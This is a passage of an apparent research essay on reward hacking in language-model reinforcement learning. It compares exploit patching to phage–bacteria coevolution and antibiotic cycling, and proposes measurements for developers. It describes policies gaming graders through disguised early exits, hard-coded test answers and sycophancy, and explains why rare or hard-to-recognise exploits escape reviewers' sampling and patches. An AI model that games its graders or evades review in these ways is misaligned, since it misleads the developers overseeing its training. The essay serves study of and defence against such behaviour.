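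A phage that uses resources to infect more hosts usually has fewer left for reproducing. A similar tradeoff is harder to find in reinforcement-learning training. A policy that uses thousands of tokens to study its grader loses reward only if the grader penalises length, the rollout reaches its token limit or the policy finds no exploit. Developers can create a tradeoff by penalising detected attempts to tamper with the grader.

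Fluctuations do not require specialised parasites. Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017), in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, modelled parasites that differ only in overall infectivity, so a more infective parasite is more infective against every host. Regular cycles still appeared under some conditions. As resistance spreads, infection becomes rarer and the benefit of resistance no longer outweighs its harm to fitness, so hosts lose it and infection returns. The cycles occurred only if resistance and infectivity each reduced fitness in other ways, and if even the best-defended hosts could still be infected at some minimum rate. The highly specific version of the model produced only irregular fluctuations that depended on chance.

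The same feedback could arise in training if developers relax their monitoring when hacking seems rare. They might do so because the models that judge solutions cost money to run and sometimes flag valid ones. Hacking could then rise and fall without the exploits becoming more or less general. A developer who saw only the overall rate of hacking could mistake this for one exploit replacing another.

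### Why rare exploits escape patches

Patching creates negative frequency dependence of its own, because developers are more likely to notice a common exploit. If an exploit appears in a share x of rollouts, the chance that a random sample of n rollouts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − x)^n

For a developer who reads 500 rollouts, this gives:

| Share of rollouts with the exploit | Chance of meeting it in 500 | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance |
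|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 29,956 |

Common exploits are therefore patched first. As in the previous section's worked example, each patch removes a competitor that had limited both rarer exploits and honest work.

Being rare protects an exploit only for a while. If an exploit stays at 0.1% of rollouts, five separate reviews of 500 rollouts each would find it about 92% of the time. An exploit that spreads also becomes easier to find. If one starts at 0.01% and triples between reviews, the developer has an 86% chance of having seen it by the time it reaches 0.27%, and a 99.8% chance by 0.81%. Regularly reading random rollouts should therefore catch a recognisable exploit while it is still rare, unless it grows many times over between reviews.

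If reviewers recognise an exploit in only a fraction s of the rollouts where it occurs, x in the formula becomes s × x. An exploit with a share of 1% that reviewers recognise one time in ten is as hard to catch as an obvious one with a share of 0.1%. In the tripling example, the hard-to-recognise exploit would reach 2.4% before the chance of detection rose to 84%. If reviewers never recognise it, s is zero, and the exploit can become as common as its reward allows. Frequency-dependent patching then stops working against it, and patches against recognisable exploits only remove its competitors. Experiments with imperfect detectors, covered later, test how far this happens in training.

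Variety can also protect hacking from patches. If a hundred different exploits each appear in 0.1% of rollouts, together they account for 10% of rollouts, and someone who reviews 500 rollouts will see about fifty hacks. Those fifty will include only about 39 of the hundred exploits, so patching every exploit found would leave the other 61 in place. A general hacking strategy could create this pattern because it produces a different exploit in each environment.

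Whether that helps the strategy depends on what the developer patches. A developer who treats the fifty hacks as separate bugs will write 39 narrow fixes. But if the developer notices that all fifty rollouts began by searching for the grader's code, they have found a single behaviour with a share of 10%, which is far easier to detect than any of the exploits it leads to. They can then hide the code or penalise the search. General hacking is therefore hard to stop by patching individual exploits, but it can be easy to notice if the behaviour behind them leaves visible traces.

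### Do coevolving parasites become more general?

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Phages and bacteria reproduce so quickly that they can coevolve within weeks. Many experiments use SBW25, a strain of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and Φ2, a phage that kills the cells it infects.

Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, used bacteria and phages to run the equivalent of a comparison between patched and unpatched training. They set up six pairs of populations under each of two treatments. In the first, the bacteria and phages evolved together through sixteen transfers to fresh medium, or about 120 bacterial generations. In the second, the researchers extracted the phages at every transfer and gave them new ancestral bacteria, so only the phages could evolve.

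They then tested the phages on bacteria from the coevolving populations, excluding the bacteria each phage population had evolved with. These unfamiliar bacteria are analogous to loopholes held out of training. Coevolved phages infected significantly more of them than the ancestral phages did, and infected them about as well as their own hosts. Phages from the fixed-host treatment showed no significant gain in host range. They had become better at exploiting their one host, the ancestral bacteria, on which they grew faster than either the ancestral or the coevolved phages.

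The researchers isolated 24 phages and 24 bacterial colonies from one coevolved population and tested every pairing. The phages infected 4.46 of the 24 colonies on average, compared with 0.54 for phages from a fixed-host population. Part of this gap may arise because the bacteria came from the coevolved phages' own population. Individual coevolved phages infected between zero and ten colonies, so coevolution had produced a mixture of narrow and broad phages. Their infections were also more nested than expected by chance (p = 0.0017), as the gene-for-gene scheme predicts.

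Phages that could infect more colonies seemed to suppress bacterial growth less. According to the fitted line, a phage that infected one colony reduced the growth of susceptible bacteria by about 38%, while one that infected ten reduced it by about 21%. The evidence is thin, because host range explained only 24% of the variation and the result was barely significant (p = 0.041). At the population level, the coevolved phages grew no more slowly than their ancestors.

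Of the biological results, this one best supports the idea that patches select for generality. But the unfamiliar bacteria were all recent descendants of the same strain and had all evolved resistance to the same phage. Phages that have coevolved with SBW25 can infect more of its variants and still fail to infect any other strain of *P. fluorescens*. By analogy, a policy that has learned to exploit many versions of one grader might fail against a grader built differently. A test for general hacking should therefore include held-out loopholes of unfamiliar kinds as well as variations on the patched ones.

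### How long do arms races last?

Researchers can freeze bacteria and phages and revive them later, so they can test parasites against hosts from the parasites' past or future. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) describes these as time-shift experiments. In an arms race, later phages infect more bacteria than earlier phages do, and later bacteria resist more phages. Under fluctuating selection, phages do best against bacteria from about their own time and may do worse against older ones.

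Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found an arms race between SBW25 and Φ2 in 2002, with both sides gaining range over time, and later studies of the same pair supported this finding. Hall and colleagues ran a longer experiment, reported in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), in which the arms race slowed while fluctuating selection on individual types continued and became more important. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* gives the length of that experiment as sixty rounds.

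Hall and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a growing loss of fitness from generality. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that some populations contained phages able to infect every host and bacteria able to resist every phage. These broadest types had evolved but had not taken over, which fits a loss of fitness better than the other possible explanation, that the populations had run out of useful mutations.

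This suggests that selection for generality can stop by itself in training, but only if generality has drawbacks. It also means that hacking could become steadily more general over a short run of patches even if the trend would later have levelled off.

Some arms races end much sooner because the host wins. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which coevolution lasted only 0.5 to 1.5 cycles of resistance and counter-adaptation. The bacteria changed the surface molecules that the phages attach to, and the phages never evolved a way to attach again. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that bacteria had more evolutionary options than phages.

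A patch that removes what a whole class of exploits depends on is the closest equivalent in training to a host losing the parasite's attachment point. For example, if the tests run in a separate environment that submitted code cannot reach, disguising an exit command no longer helps. If a filter only searches for the command's text, the command still works when disguised in a new way. Two runs with the same number of patches could therefore have opposite outcomes, depending on the mix of the two kinds.

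### Mixing and other conditions

The same bacterium and phage can show either kind of dynamics, depending on where they live. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew SBW25 and Φ2 in compost. They left some populations undisturbed, stirred others daily and constantly shook a third set in a mixture of soil and water. Each treatment had six populations. They sampled the populations over two weeks and compared bacteria and phages from different days.

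In the undisturbed and daily-stirred compost, bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than earlier or later bacteria did, which points to fluctuating selection. The phages' infectivity did not change significantly over time. In the shaken mixture, resistance and infectivity both rose steadily, as in an arms race.

The researchers' explanation is that mixing exposes hosts to more parasites, which makes broad resistance more useful. Their simulations, which combined gene-for-gene and matching-allele genes, supported this. Mixing shifted the hosts from fluctuations towards an arms race when infection was unlikely, while an arms race occurred with or without mixing when infection was likely. Mixing never had the opposite effect.

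Mixing also increased bacterial density, which could have been the real cause. To check, the researchers added nutrients to compost. Bacterial density rose, but the fluctuations continued. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, had found that extra nutrients shifted coevolution towards an arms race. Gómez and colleagues' result shows that this does not hold everywhere. However, the added nutrients also reduced phage density, so the test did not reproduce every effect of mixing.

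*Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports on an experiment that moved the same bacterium and phage between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor media. As the title indicates, rapid changes of medium held back the arms race by interrupting the spread of new types through the population.

In training, the nearest equivalent of mixing is the variety of graders used between policy updates. Steps as large as Xiaomi's could include many graders at once. An exploit that works on only one grader would then earn reward on a small part of each batch, while a broad exploit would earn it across many tasks. If developers trained on one family of environments at a time, a specific exploit could dominate each stage and become useless in the next. The biology suggests that the mixed schedule would favour generality more strongly, but mixing also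 spreads effective patches across every batch, and we cannot tell from the phage experiments which effect would be larger in training.

Both arms races and negative frequency dependence occur outside the laboratory. Retel and colleagues' examples of arms races include phages of *Flavobacterium* in fish farms and fruit flies that resist the sigma virus. Their examples of negative frequency dependence include flax rust, the original gene-for-gene system, and the water flea *Daphnia magna* with a bacterium that infects it. Researchers revived dormant water fleas and bacteria from layers of pond sediment spanning decades and found that the bacteria were, on average, most infective to water fleas from their own layer.

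*Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes another field case, with monthly samples from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees over six months. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from the same time or the recent past. They had lost some of their ability to infect older bacteria, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing generality. Penczykowski and colleagues add that the bacteria's susceptibility varied strongly over the season, with an average peak of 35% in July, so comparing only two dates could easily mislead.

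### When people choose the defence

Antibiotic resistance, with bacteria as the parasites and drugs as the defences, is a closer parallel to patching loopholes than natural coevolution is, because doctors who switch between antibiotics choose the next defence, while natural hosts do not plan theirs. *Fighting microbial drug resistance* compares multidrug resistance with the evolution of generalists and notes that, according to population-genetic theory, cycling between antibiotics is likely to select for such resistance.

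The outcome should depend on how resistance to one drug affects the response to another. In cross-resistance, bacteria that evolve resistance to drug A also become more resistant to drug B, even before anyone has used B. In collateral sensitivity, they become easier to kill with B.

In *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance*, Kim, Lieberman and Kishony (2014) evolved 120 populations of *Staphylococcus aureus* for 22 days under trimethoprim, neomycin or ciprofloxacin alone, a mixture of two of these drugs, or two of them on alternating days. Each day they grew every population at a range of doses and continued with the bacteria from the highest dose that permitted growth, so the dose rose as resistance evolved. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much resistance evolved over 11 days of exposure to each drug.

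| Alternated drugs | Resistance that evolved more slowly | Reduction in speed | Resistance that was not slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim and neomycin | Trimethoprim | 41% | Neomycin |
| Neomycin and ciprofloxacin | Ciprofloxacin | 54% | Neomycin |
| Trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin | Trimethoprim | 40% | Ciprofloxacin |

Alternation thus slowed resistance to only one drug in each pair. To find out why, the researchers isolated at least 40 mutants resistant to each drug, most of them probably with a single mutation, and exposed them to the other two drugs. Most trimethoprim-resistant mutants had become more sensitive to ciprofloxacin, so the days on ciprofloxacin selected against them. Average cross-resistance correctly predicted five of the six outcomes. The exception was ciprofloxacin resistance under alternation with neomycin, which slowed the most even though the measurements had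 suggested it would not slow.

Alternating the drugs slowed the evolution of resistance, but the genetic results indicate that it also made resistance more general. Mutations in the gene *rsbW*, which give weak resistance to both trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin, appeared in 14 of the 20 populations that alternated between those drugs, in one of the ten treated with trimethoprim alone and in none of the ten treated with ciprofloxacin alone. These mutations were less effective against trimethoprim than specialised ones, but they spread because they also helped on the days with ciprofloxacin.

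Evidence that hacking has become more general would also not show that the patches were counterproductive. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, resistance evolved faster under a single unchanging drug, which is equivalent to a developer leaving loopholes unpatched.

Alternation also differs from patching in that each drug is withdrawn when the next one arrives, whereas patches normally stay. A run with two patches is more like treatment with a mixture, in which bacteria face both drugs at once. The mixtures slowed resistance in all three pairs. They clearly worked better than alternation for trimethoprim and neomycin, and the results for the other pairs were similar or mixed. *rsbW* mutations were also common under the mixture of trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin, so keeping both defences in place did not remove the selection for generality.

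Later work gives reasons to doubt that collateral sensitivity is reliable. In *Population diversity jeopardizes the efficacy of antibiotic cycling*, Jiao, Baym and colleagues tested 3,317 resistant *S. aureus* mutants with a pair of drugs for which resistance to either usually increased sensitivity to the other. Selection for resistance to the first drug could lower resistance to the second in small populations, as hoped, but could raise it in large ones, because rare mutants resistant to both drugs were present and took over. Even small populations could become resistant to both through a series of steps.

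Population size corresponds roughly to the number of rollouts. A strategy that the policy samples once in 10,000 attempts will probably not appear in an experiment with a few hundred rollouts, but it will appear two or three times in one of Xiaomi's steps, which contain about 25,000 rollouts each. Small tests of a patch may therefore miss rare behaviour that the patch later selects for in a large run.

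Collateral effects also vary from one population to the next. *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* cites ten *E. coli* strains that evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin; eight became more sensitive to gentamicin and seven to fosfomycin. *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* warns that such effects are often not repeatable. In *Sequential antibiotic exposure restores antibiotic susceptibility*, Chowdhury and Findlay (2025) ran more than 450 evolution experiments on four proposed drug cycles. Resistance evolved readily, and collateral sensitivity did not stop bacteria from becoming resistant to several drugs.

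The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Kim and colleagues measured how fast resistance evolved and found that alternating drugs delayed it. Chowdhury and Findlay looked at whether resistance to several drugs evolved at all, and found that it did. A training run ends after a set number of steps, so a delay can be enough.

Developers could measure collateral effects between patches in a similar way. They would test a policy that has learned to get round patch A on graders with an unfamiliar defence B, alongside a copy saved before it learned to do so. More hacking in the later copy would be cross-resistance, and less would be collateral sensitivity. Lu and colleagues' late repairs do not provide this test, because their policy stopped earning reward from exploits on the repaired tasks and never learned to get round the repairs. Collateral sensitivity is plausible for some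 pairs of defences. For example, a policy that disguises its exit command to defeat a text filter has to write more unusual code, which may be easier for a judging model to detect.

### Telling the regimes apart in a training run

The phage and antibiotic experiments suggest several measurements that would help to place a training run in one regime or the other:

| What to measure | Arms race towards general hacking | Succession of specific exploits |
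|---|---|---|
| Exploits from throughout the run, tried on every version of the graders | Nested: later exploits work wherever earlier ones did, and on more versions | Each exploit works on a few versions, with little overlap |
| Later policies on earlier graders | Hack at least as much as the policies of that time | Hack less than the policies of that time |
| Hacking under an unfamiliar defence, after learning to beat another | Increases | Stays the same or decreases |
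| Reward for broad and narrow exploits where both work | About equal | Clearly lower for broad exploits |

In the time-shift test, almost any policy will do badly on graders from later in the run, because those graders have been patched against its exploits. This would happen in both regimes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Testing later policies on earlier graders is more informative, although a later policy may hack less because it can now solve the tasks. Developers can reduce this problem by using tasks that neither the earlier nor the later policy solves honestly.

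Developers should also compare the reward for broad exploits with the reward for honest work. If broad exploits earn more reward and have no added drawback, the phage results give little reason to expect the arms race to slow.

Finally, developers can measure how strongly their patching depends on frequency by mixing known hacks into the rollouts that reviewers read and counting how many the reviewers recognise. This gives an estimate of s for each kind of exploit. The other tests require old copies of the policy and the graders, the equivalent of a biologist's frozen samples. Developers who already save copies of the policy for rollback would only need to save each version of the graders too.

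## Why shared parameters change the prediction

The replicator equation and the host-parasite models treat behaviours as separate types, but a policy produces all its behaviours with the same parameters. Rewarding one exploit can therefore make the policy more likely to use others it has never tried, and discouraging that exploit after a patch can make the others less likely again.

### How one update reaches other behaviours

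Let y be a rollout that the policy has just produced, and let z be any other response, perhaps to a different prompt. A simple policy gradient update moves the model's parameters by

η A(y) ∇ log π(y)

Here η is the learning rate, A(y) is the advantage of y, and π(y) is its probability. The gradient, ∇ log π(y), is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise log π(y) fastest. After a small step, log π(z) changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

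change in log π(z) ≈ η A(y) ⟨∇ log π(y), ∇ log π(z)⟩

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. It is positive if the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways, and zero if they depend on different parameters. If it is negative, making y more likely makes z less likely. The approximation leaves out terms of order η², which are small because developers use small learning rates.

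Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a token-by-token version of this result and splits the inner product into two parts. One part depends on how similarly the model represents two contexts internally. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the representations of different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction. As long as these similarities are positive, this part of an update favours the rewarded token over every other token in any context. A reward for a rollout containing `sys.exit(0)` would therefore push the policy slightly towards that command in unrelated programs. The other part depends on how the rest of the network computes its representations and can distinguish between contexts better.

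*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to first order, training on y affects z as much as training on z affects y. It also cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so it is reasonable to treat the inner products as constant for a while.

### The Lande equation

Biologists have a similar equation for traits that share genes. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, gives it as

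Δz̄ = G β

and credits it to Russell Lande, with later work by Lande and Arnold. Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly fitness depends on each trait when the others are held constant. G is a matrix of the genetic variances of the traits and the covariances between them.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the equation to divide a trait's response into two parts. The direct response is the trait's genetic variance times its selection gradient. The indirect response is the sum of the selection gradients of all other traits, each weighted by that trait's genetic covariance with the first. As an invented example, suppose plant height has a genetic variance of 1, a genetic covariance of 0.5 with flower size and a selection gradient of 0.2, and there is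 no selection on flower size. Height then increases by 0.2 per generation, and flower size still increases by 0.1.

Averaging the first-order result over many rollouts gives it the same form:

change in log π(z) ≈ η Σ π(y) A(y) ⟨∇ log π(y), ∇ log π(z)⟩

The inner products correspond to G, and the frequency of each behaviour times its advantage corresponds to β. A behaviour that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the sum, but its own probability can still change. The analogy is between the two equations, not between what the matrices measure, since G describes variation within a population and the inner products describe overlap within a single model.

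### Evidence that reward spreads

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model on one kind of hacking can increase a very different kind. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

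*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure such influences, and it uses 325 recorded training runs on programming problems. Its simulator gives each prompt a probability of a correct answer, a hack or something else. After each training step, the sampled rollouts shift these probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch, by amounts the simulator learns from past runs. The simulator allows one prompt to influence another more than the other influences it.

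The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when half of all rollouts would be hacks in eight unseen training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5% because runs of the same set-up varied so much. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier takeover.

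A hack's initial frequency was also a poor predictor of whether it would spread. In one environment, the prompt showed example tests, and a program could pass by satisfying only those. Carelessly wrong programs that passed this way were common at first, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. The prompt with the strongest estimated influence on hacking elsewhere had produced a program that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. A developer without time to patch everything could start with prompts like this one.

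The order of the prompts also mattered. The researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings that delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. However, the simulator treats all hacks as one category, so it shows how hacking spreads between prompts, not between kinds of exploit.

Developers can also try to reduce parameter sharing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines learned hacking to an adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers can remove afterwards. With the adapter still in place, the model also hard-coded test answers in a new environment, a kind of hack absent from its training.

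### Where a penalty goes

When a patched exploit gets a negative advantage, the same formula lowers the probability of any behaviour whose gradient overlaps with the exploit's. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, a countermeasure trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. It had a larger effect on padding answers, another hack, and cut their average length from 347 to 178 tokens. The model's internal representations of sycophancy and padding were also closer to each other than to those of code gaming, which fits the idea that the effect on other hacks depends on overlap.

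Honest work can also overlap with exploits. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took mathematics questions for which a model had produced both right and wrong answers, applied one GRPO update per question and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. Some right answers gained little or became less likely. Without the penalties on wrong answers, many of these gains were several times larger. The right answers that gained least came from questions where a wrong answer was nearly right or had only a formatting error. An early exit at the end of otherwise sound code could cause the same problem, because the update penalises the sound code along with the exit. Penalties still helped overall, since training without any lowered average performance by 1.3%.

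Penalising an exploit also shifts probability to the alternatives. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when GRPO penalises a token, the scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose that, where a program could exit early, the policy writes a plain exit 30% of the time, a disguised exit 10% of the time and honest code 60% of the time. Penalising the plain exit then raises the score of honest code six times as much as that of the disguised exit. If the patch comes late, when the plain exit is at 80%, the disguised exit at 15% and honest code at 5%, the disguised exit's score rises three times as much as that of honest code. A late patch that does not also stop the disguised exit therefore favours it over honest code.

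*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds it strongest when the penalised response is already unlikely. The effect should therefore be limited in reinforcement learning, where the policy seldom samples unlikely responses, so training seldom penalises them.

### A two-exploit example

Suppose a policy can exit early on some tasks and copy a stored answer on others, and that three adjustable numbers control both exploits. The number s sets its general tendency to look for flaws in a grader, a affects only early exits, and b affects only copying. All three start at zero. On tasks where each exploit is possible, its log odds against honest work are

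early exit: s + a − 4.6

copying: s + b − 6.9

These give starting shares of 1% for early exits and 0.1% for copying. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any improvement at honest work.

At first, only the early-exit loophole is open. Each update moves s and a equally, because the log odds of exiting early depend equally on both. Once training has raised those log odds by 6, s and a have each risen by 3. The log odds of copying have therefore also risen by 3, although the policy has not yet copied an answer. A patch then makes the advantage of exiting early negative, so s and a fall together.

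| Stage | Early exits on patched tasks | Copying on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| When the patch arrives | 80% | 2.0% |
| After the exit's log odds fall by 4 | 6.9% | 0.27% |
| After they fall by 6 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| After they fall by 8 | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| After they fall by 6, if the policy recognises patched tasks | 1.0% | 1.1% |

If a loophole that rewards copying opened when the old one was patched, 27% of groups of sixteen rollouts would include a copied answer, compared with 1.6% before training. Training on the old exploit would therefore lead the policy to find the new one much sooner. But if the penalty reduces copying by more than the reward increased it, copying ends up rarer than it was before training.

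The last row assumes that patched tasks look different, perhaps because their test files are visibly locked. The policy can then learn a fourth number that applies only to those tasks. Here it accounts for four-fifths of the fall, and s and a account for a tenth each. A developer who checked only the patched tasks would see a complete recovery, because early exits return to 1% there. But early exits still make up 55% of rollouts on tasks where the same loophole remains open, and copying is eleven times as common as at the start.

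If R is the amount that training adds to the exploit's log odds before the patch and D is the amount it removes afterwards, the log odds of the other exploit change by

c₁R − c₂D

where c₁ and c₂ are the fractions that carry over. In the table, c₁ is 0.5, and c₂ is 0.5 except in the last row, where it is 0.1. Early patches keep R small. D often falls short of R, because the policy stops sampling the exploit as it becomes rare and because groups without a valid solution apply no penalty. Lu and colleagues' runs fit this pattern, because early repairs prevented hacking on held-out loopholes and late ones did not.

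### Evolution under changing goals

So far we have treated the overlap between behaviours as fixed. But a long series of related changes could increase it, so that what the policy learns from one exploit helps it more with the next. Biologists have studied a similar possibility in simulations of evolution under changing goals.

In 2007, Kashtan, Noor and Alon reported that simulated populations reached a goal faster when it kept alternating with related goals than when it stayed fixed. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises those results. The speedup was larger for harder goals. For logic circuits, a goal that took ten times as long to reach when it stayed fixed had about five times the speedup.

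Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether such populations also adapt faster to goals they have never met. They evolved circuits made of simple logic gates, with four inputs and one output. A circuit's fitness was the share of input combinations for which it gave the right output. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Some populations kept this goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, for example by replacing one XOR with a function that is true if its inputs match. Every goal combined one result computed from x and y with another computed from w and z. The researchers ran a parallel experiment with simulated RNA molecules, whose goals were folded shapes with interchangeable parts.

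Within a few thousand generations, populations with changing goals could adapt to each switch with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt. The researchers then had the two kinds of population compete on goals that were new to both. When a new goal recombined familiar parts, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA. When one part was unfamiliar, they still won about 70% of the circuit runs, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of population in the RNA runs. When the goals were randomly chosen logic functions, the two kinds of circuit did equally well.

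The changing-goal populations were also less genetically diverse, because their adaptability came from the structure of each individual. By analogy, a policy whose rollouts all look alike could still find a new exploit quickly.

### Why changing goals can speed up learning

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues explain the speedup with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In its smallest version, a system multiplies one input by p and another by q, both adjustable, and outputs the sum. One goal requires the inputs 1 and 1 to give 1, so p + q = 1. The other requires the inputs 1 and −1 to give 1, so p − q = 1. Each goal alone has infinitely many solutions. A small penalty on large values of p and q makes p = q = 0.5 the best solution to the first goal, but a population approaches it very slowly because the other solutions are almost as good. Alternating between the goals quickly drives the system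 to p = 1 and q = 0, the only solution to both.

Changing goals thus lead to a structure that works for all of them. But in larger versions of the model, two random goals usually have no common solution, and the system does poorly at both. A series of patched graders always shares at least one solution, because honest work satisfies every correct grader. If every grader has gaps, a general strategy of looking for gaps is another. The same mechanism could therefore speed up learning of either strategy, depending on which earns more reward and is easier to reach from the policy's current behaviour.

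### What patches would need to share

Several conditions would have to hold for patches to train a policy in hacking the way changing goals trained the circuits. One is that the loopholes remaining after each patch share steps. For example, if one grader checks for a completion message, the next for an output file and a third for a log entry, the policy has to find out what each grader checks for and then fake it, so most of what it learned before still applies. Much less carries over if a grader that checks for a message is replaced by a judge that the policy has to persuade.

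Hacking would also have to earn reward after each patch. If a patch closes every route except honest work, the changing graders select for honest work. The policy also needs enough time between patches to learn each new exploit, but not so much that it specialises. In the simulations, switching rates spanning several orders of magnitude worked.

In the simulations, the adaptable circuits used more gates than necessary. Once a goal became permanent, even slight selection for smaller circuits eliminated their advantage in adaptability within a few tens of generations. A policy could lose general hacking skill in the same way after patching stops if simpler behaviour earned more reward.

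The idea has some support outside simulations, though not from language models. AMOLF's *Change accelerates stalled evolution* describes laboratory work in which a changing environment restarted the stalled evolution of an *E. coli* protein, and the risk that alternating antibiotics could speed up resistance in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, alternating antibiotics slowed resistance, so the effect depends on which environments alternate.

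It is also hard to say in advance which changes count as related. *Introduction*, a post about modularity on the Alignment Forum, argues that the papers on changing goals never properly define a modular change in the environment. The circuit and matrix models do have a definition for their own goals, but nobody has an equivalent one for graders. A developer could estimate relatedness by training copies of a policy on one loophole and measuring how quickly each learns to exploit another loophole.

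*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* may describe a case of this kind. Some models were trained on real historical rules that were patched after each exploit. They found more of the loopholes planted in unfamiliar rule systems than models trained directly on those systems did, and the best checkpoint led by more than 15 percentage points. The training material also differed, so the patches may not explain the gap.

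### Other differences from biology

Biological populations usually have to wait for a useful mutation, but a language model's pretraining data includes text about exit commands, test files and cheating, so many exploits already have some probability before reinforcement learning begins. Tomihari cites studies which found that reinforcement learning mostly reweights solutions a model already has and amplifies patterns from pretraining. This favours the prediction that patches select for general hacking, because the general strategy does not have to evolve first. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that earns 0.4 more than honest work needs about 17 units of time to grow from one rollout in a million to one in a thousand. Pretraining could remove that delay by making the strategy more common at the start. But a new exploit that appears soon after a patch is weak evidence of selection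 for generality, since the policy may already have been able to produce it before the patch.

Developers can anticipate exploits, which favours a decline in hacking. If they find one exploit and close related loopholes before the policy uses them, R stays at zero for the related exploits. But this works only if developers can keep up. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite Anthropic's report that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

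Rollback also favours a decline. In the two-exploit example, returning to the copy saved before training restores both exploits to their original shares at once, including the copying that no developer had noticed. A penalty would achieve this only if it exactly reversed the change in s. A rollback of a few days, like Anthropic's, removes only what the policy learned in that time, so any general tendency to hack that it acquired earlier survives. Rollback also discards progress at honest work, which makes hacking more rewarding relative to honest work when training resumes.

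Finally, training runs contain few patches by evolutionary standards. The circuits went through at least a hundred changes of goal before they could adapt rapidly, and each change affected the whole population. *Avalon-M1* had a similar number of fixes, but they averaged fewer than three per repository. With so few patches, hacking is more likely to decline if the policy has to develop a general strategy from scratch. The small number offers less protection if pretraining has already supplied a general strategy, because a single patch can remove the specific exploit that was outcompeting it. A small number of changes can matter in biology too. Poullain and colleagues' phages gained a broader host range in only sixteen transfers.

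## Experiments that close loopholes while the model trains

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* studied loopholes in laws and other written rules, not in code. Every successful exploit led to a patch, so each patch responded to something the same model had just done. One run accumulated 58 patches.

### A new patch after every exploit

The benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 of them from real regulations with documented loopholes, such as US rules on share trading by company insiders. They left out the amendments that later closed those loopholes and used them as the answer key. Another 20 systems have planted loopholes, and the last 20 set those same systems in invented worlds without changing the structure of the rules or the points.

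A 30-billion-parameter policy reads the rules, the patches so far and a list of what earns or loses points, for example 1 point per 1,000 views of a post and −100 for a suspended account. It then writes a plan. Google's Gemini-3-flash turns the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects and adds up the points. Gemini also writes the patches, which are sentences added to the next prompt. In the standard set-up, each rule system gets ten rounds of six plans, with one policy update per round.

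A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns

reward = bonus + rank

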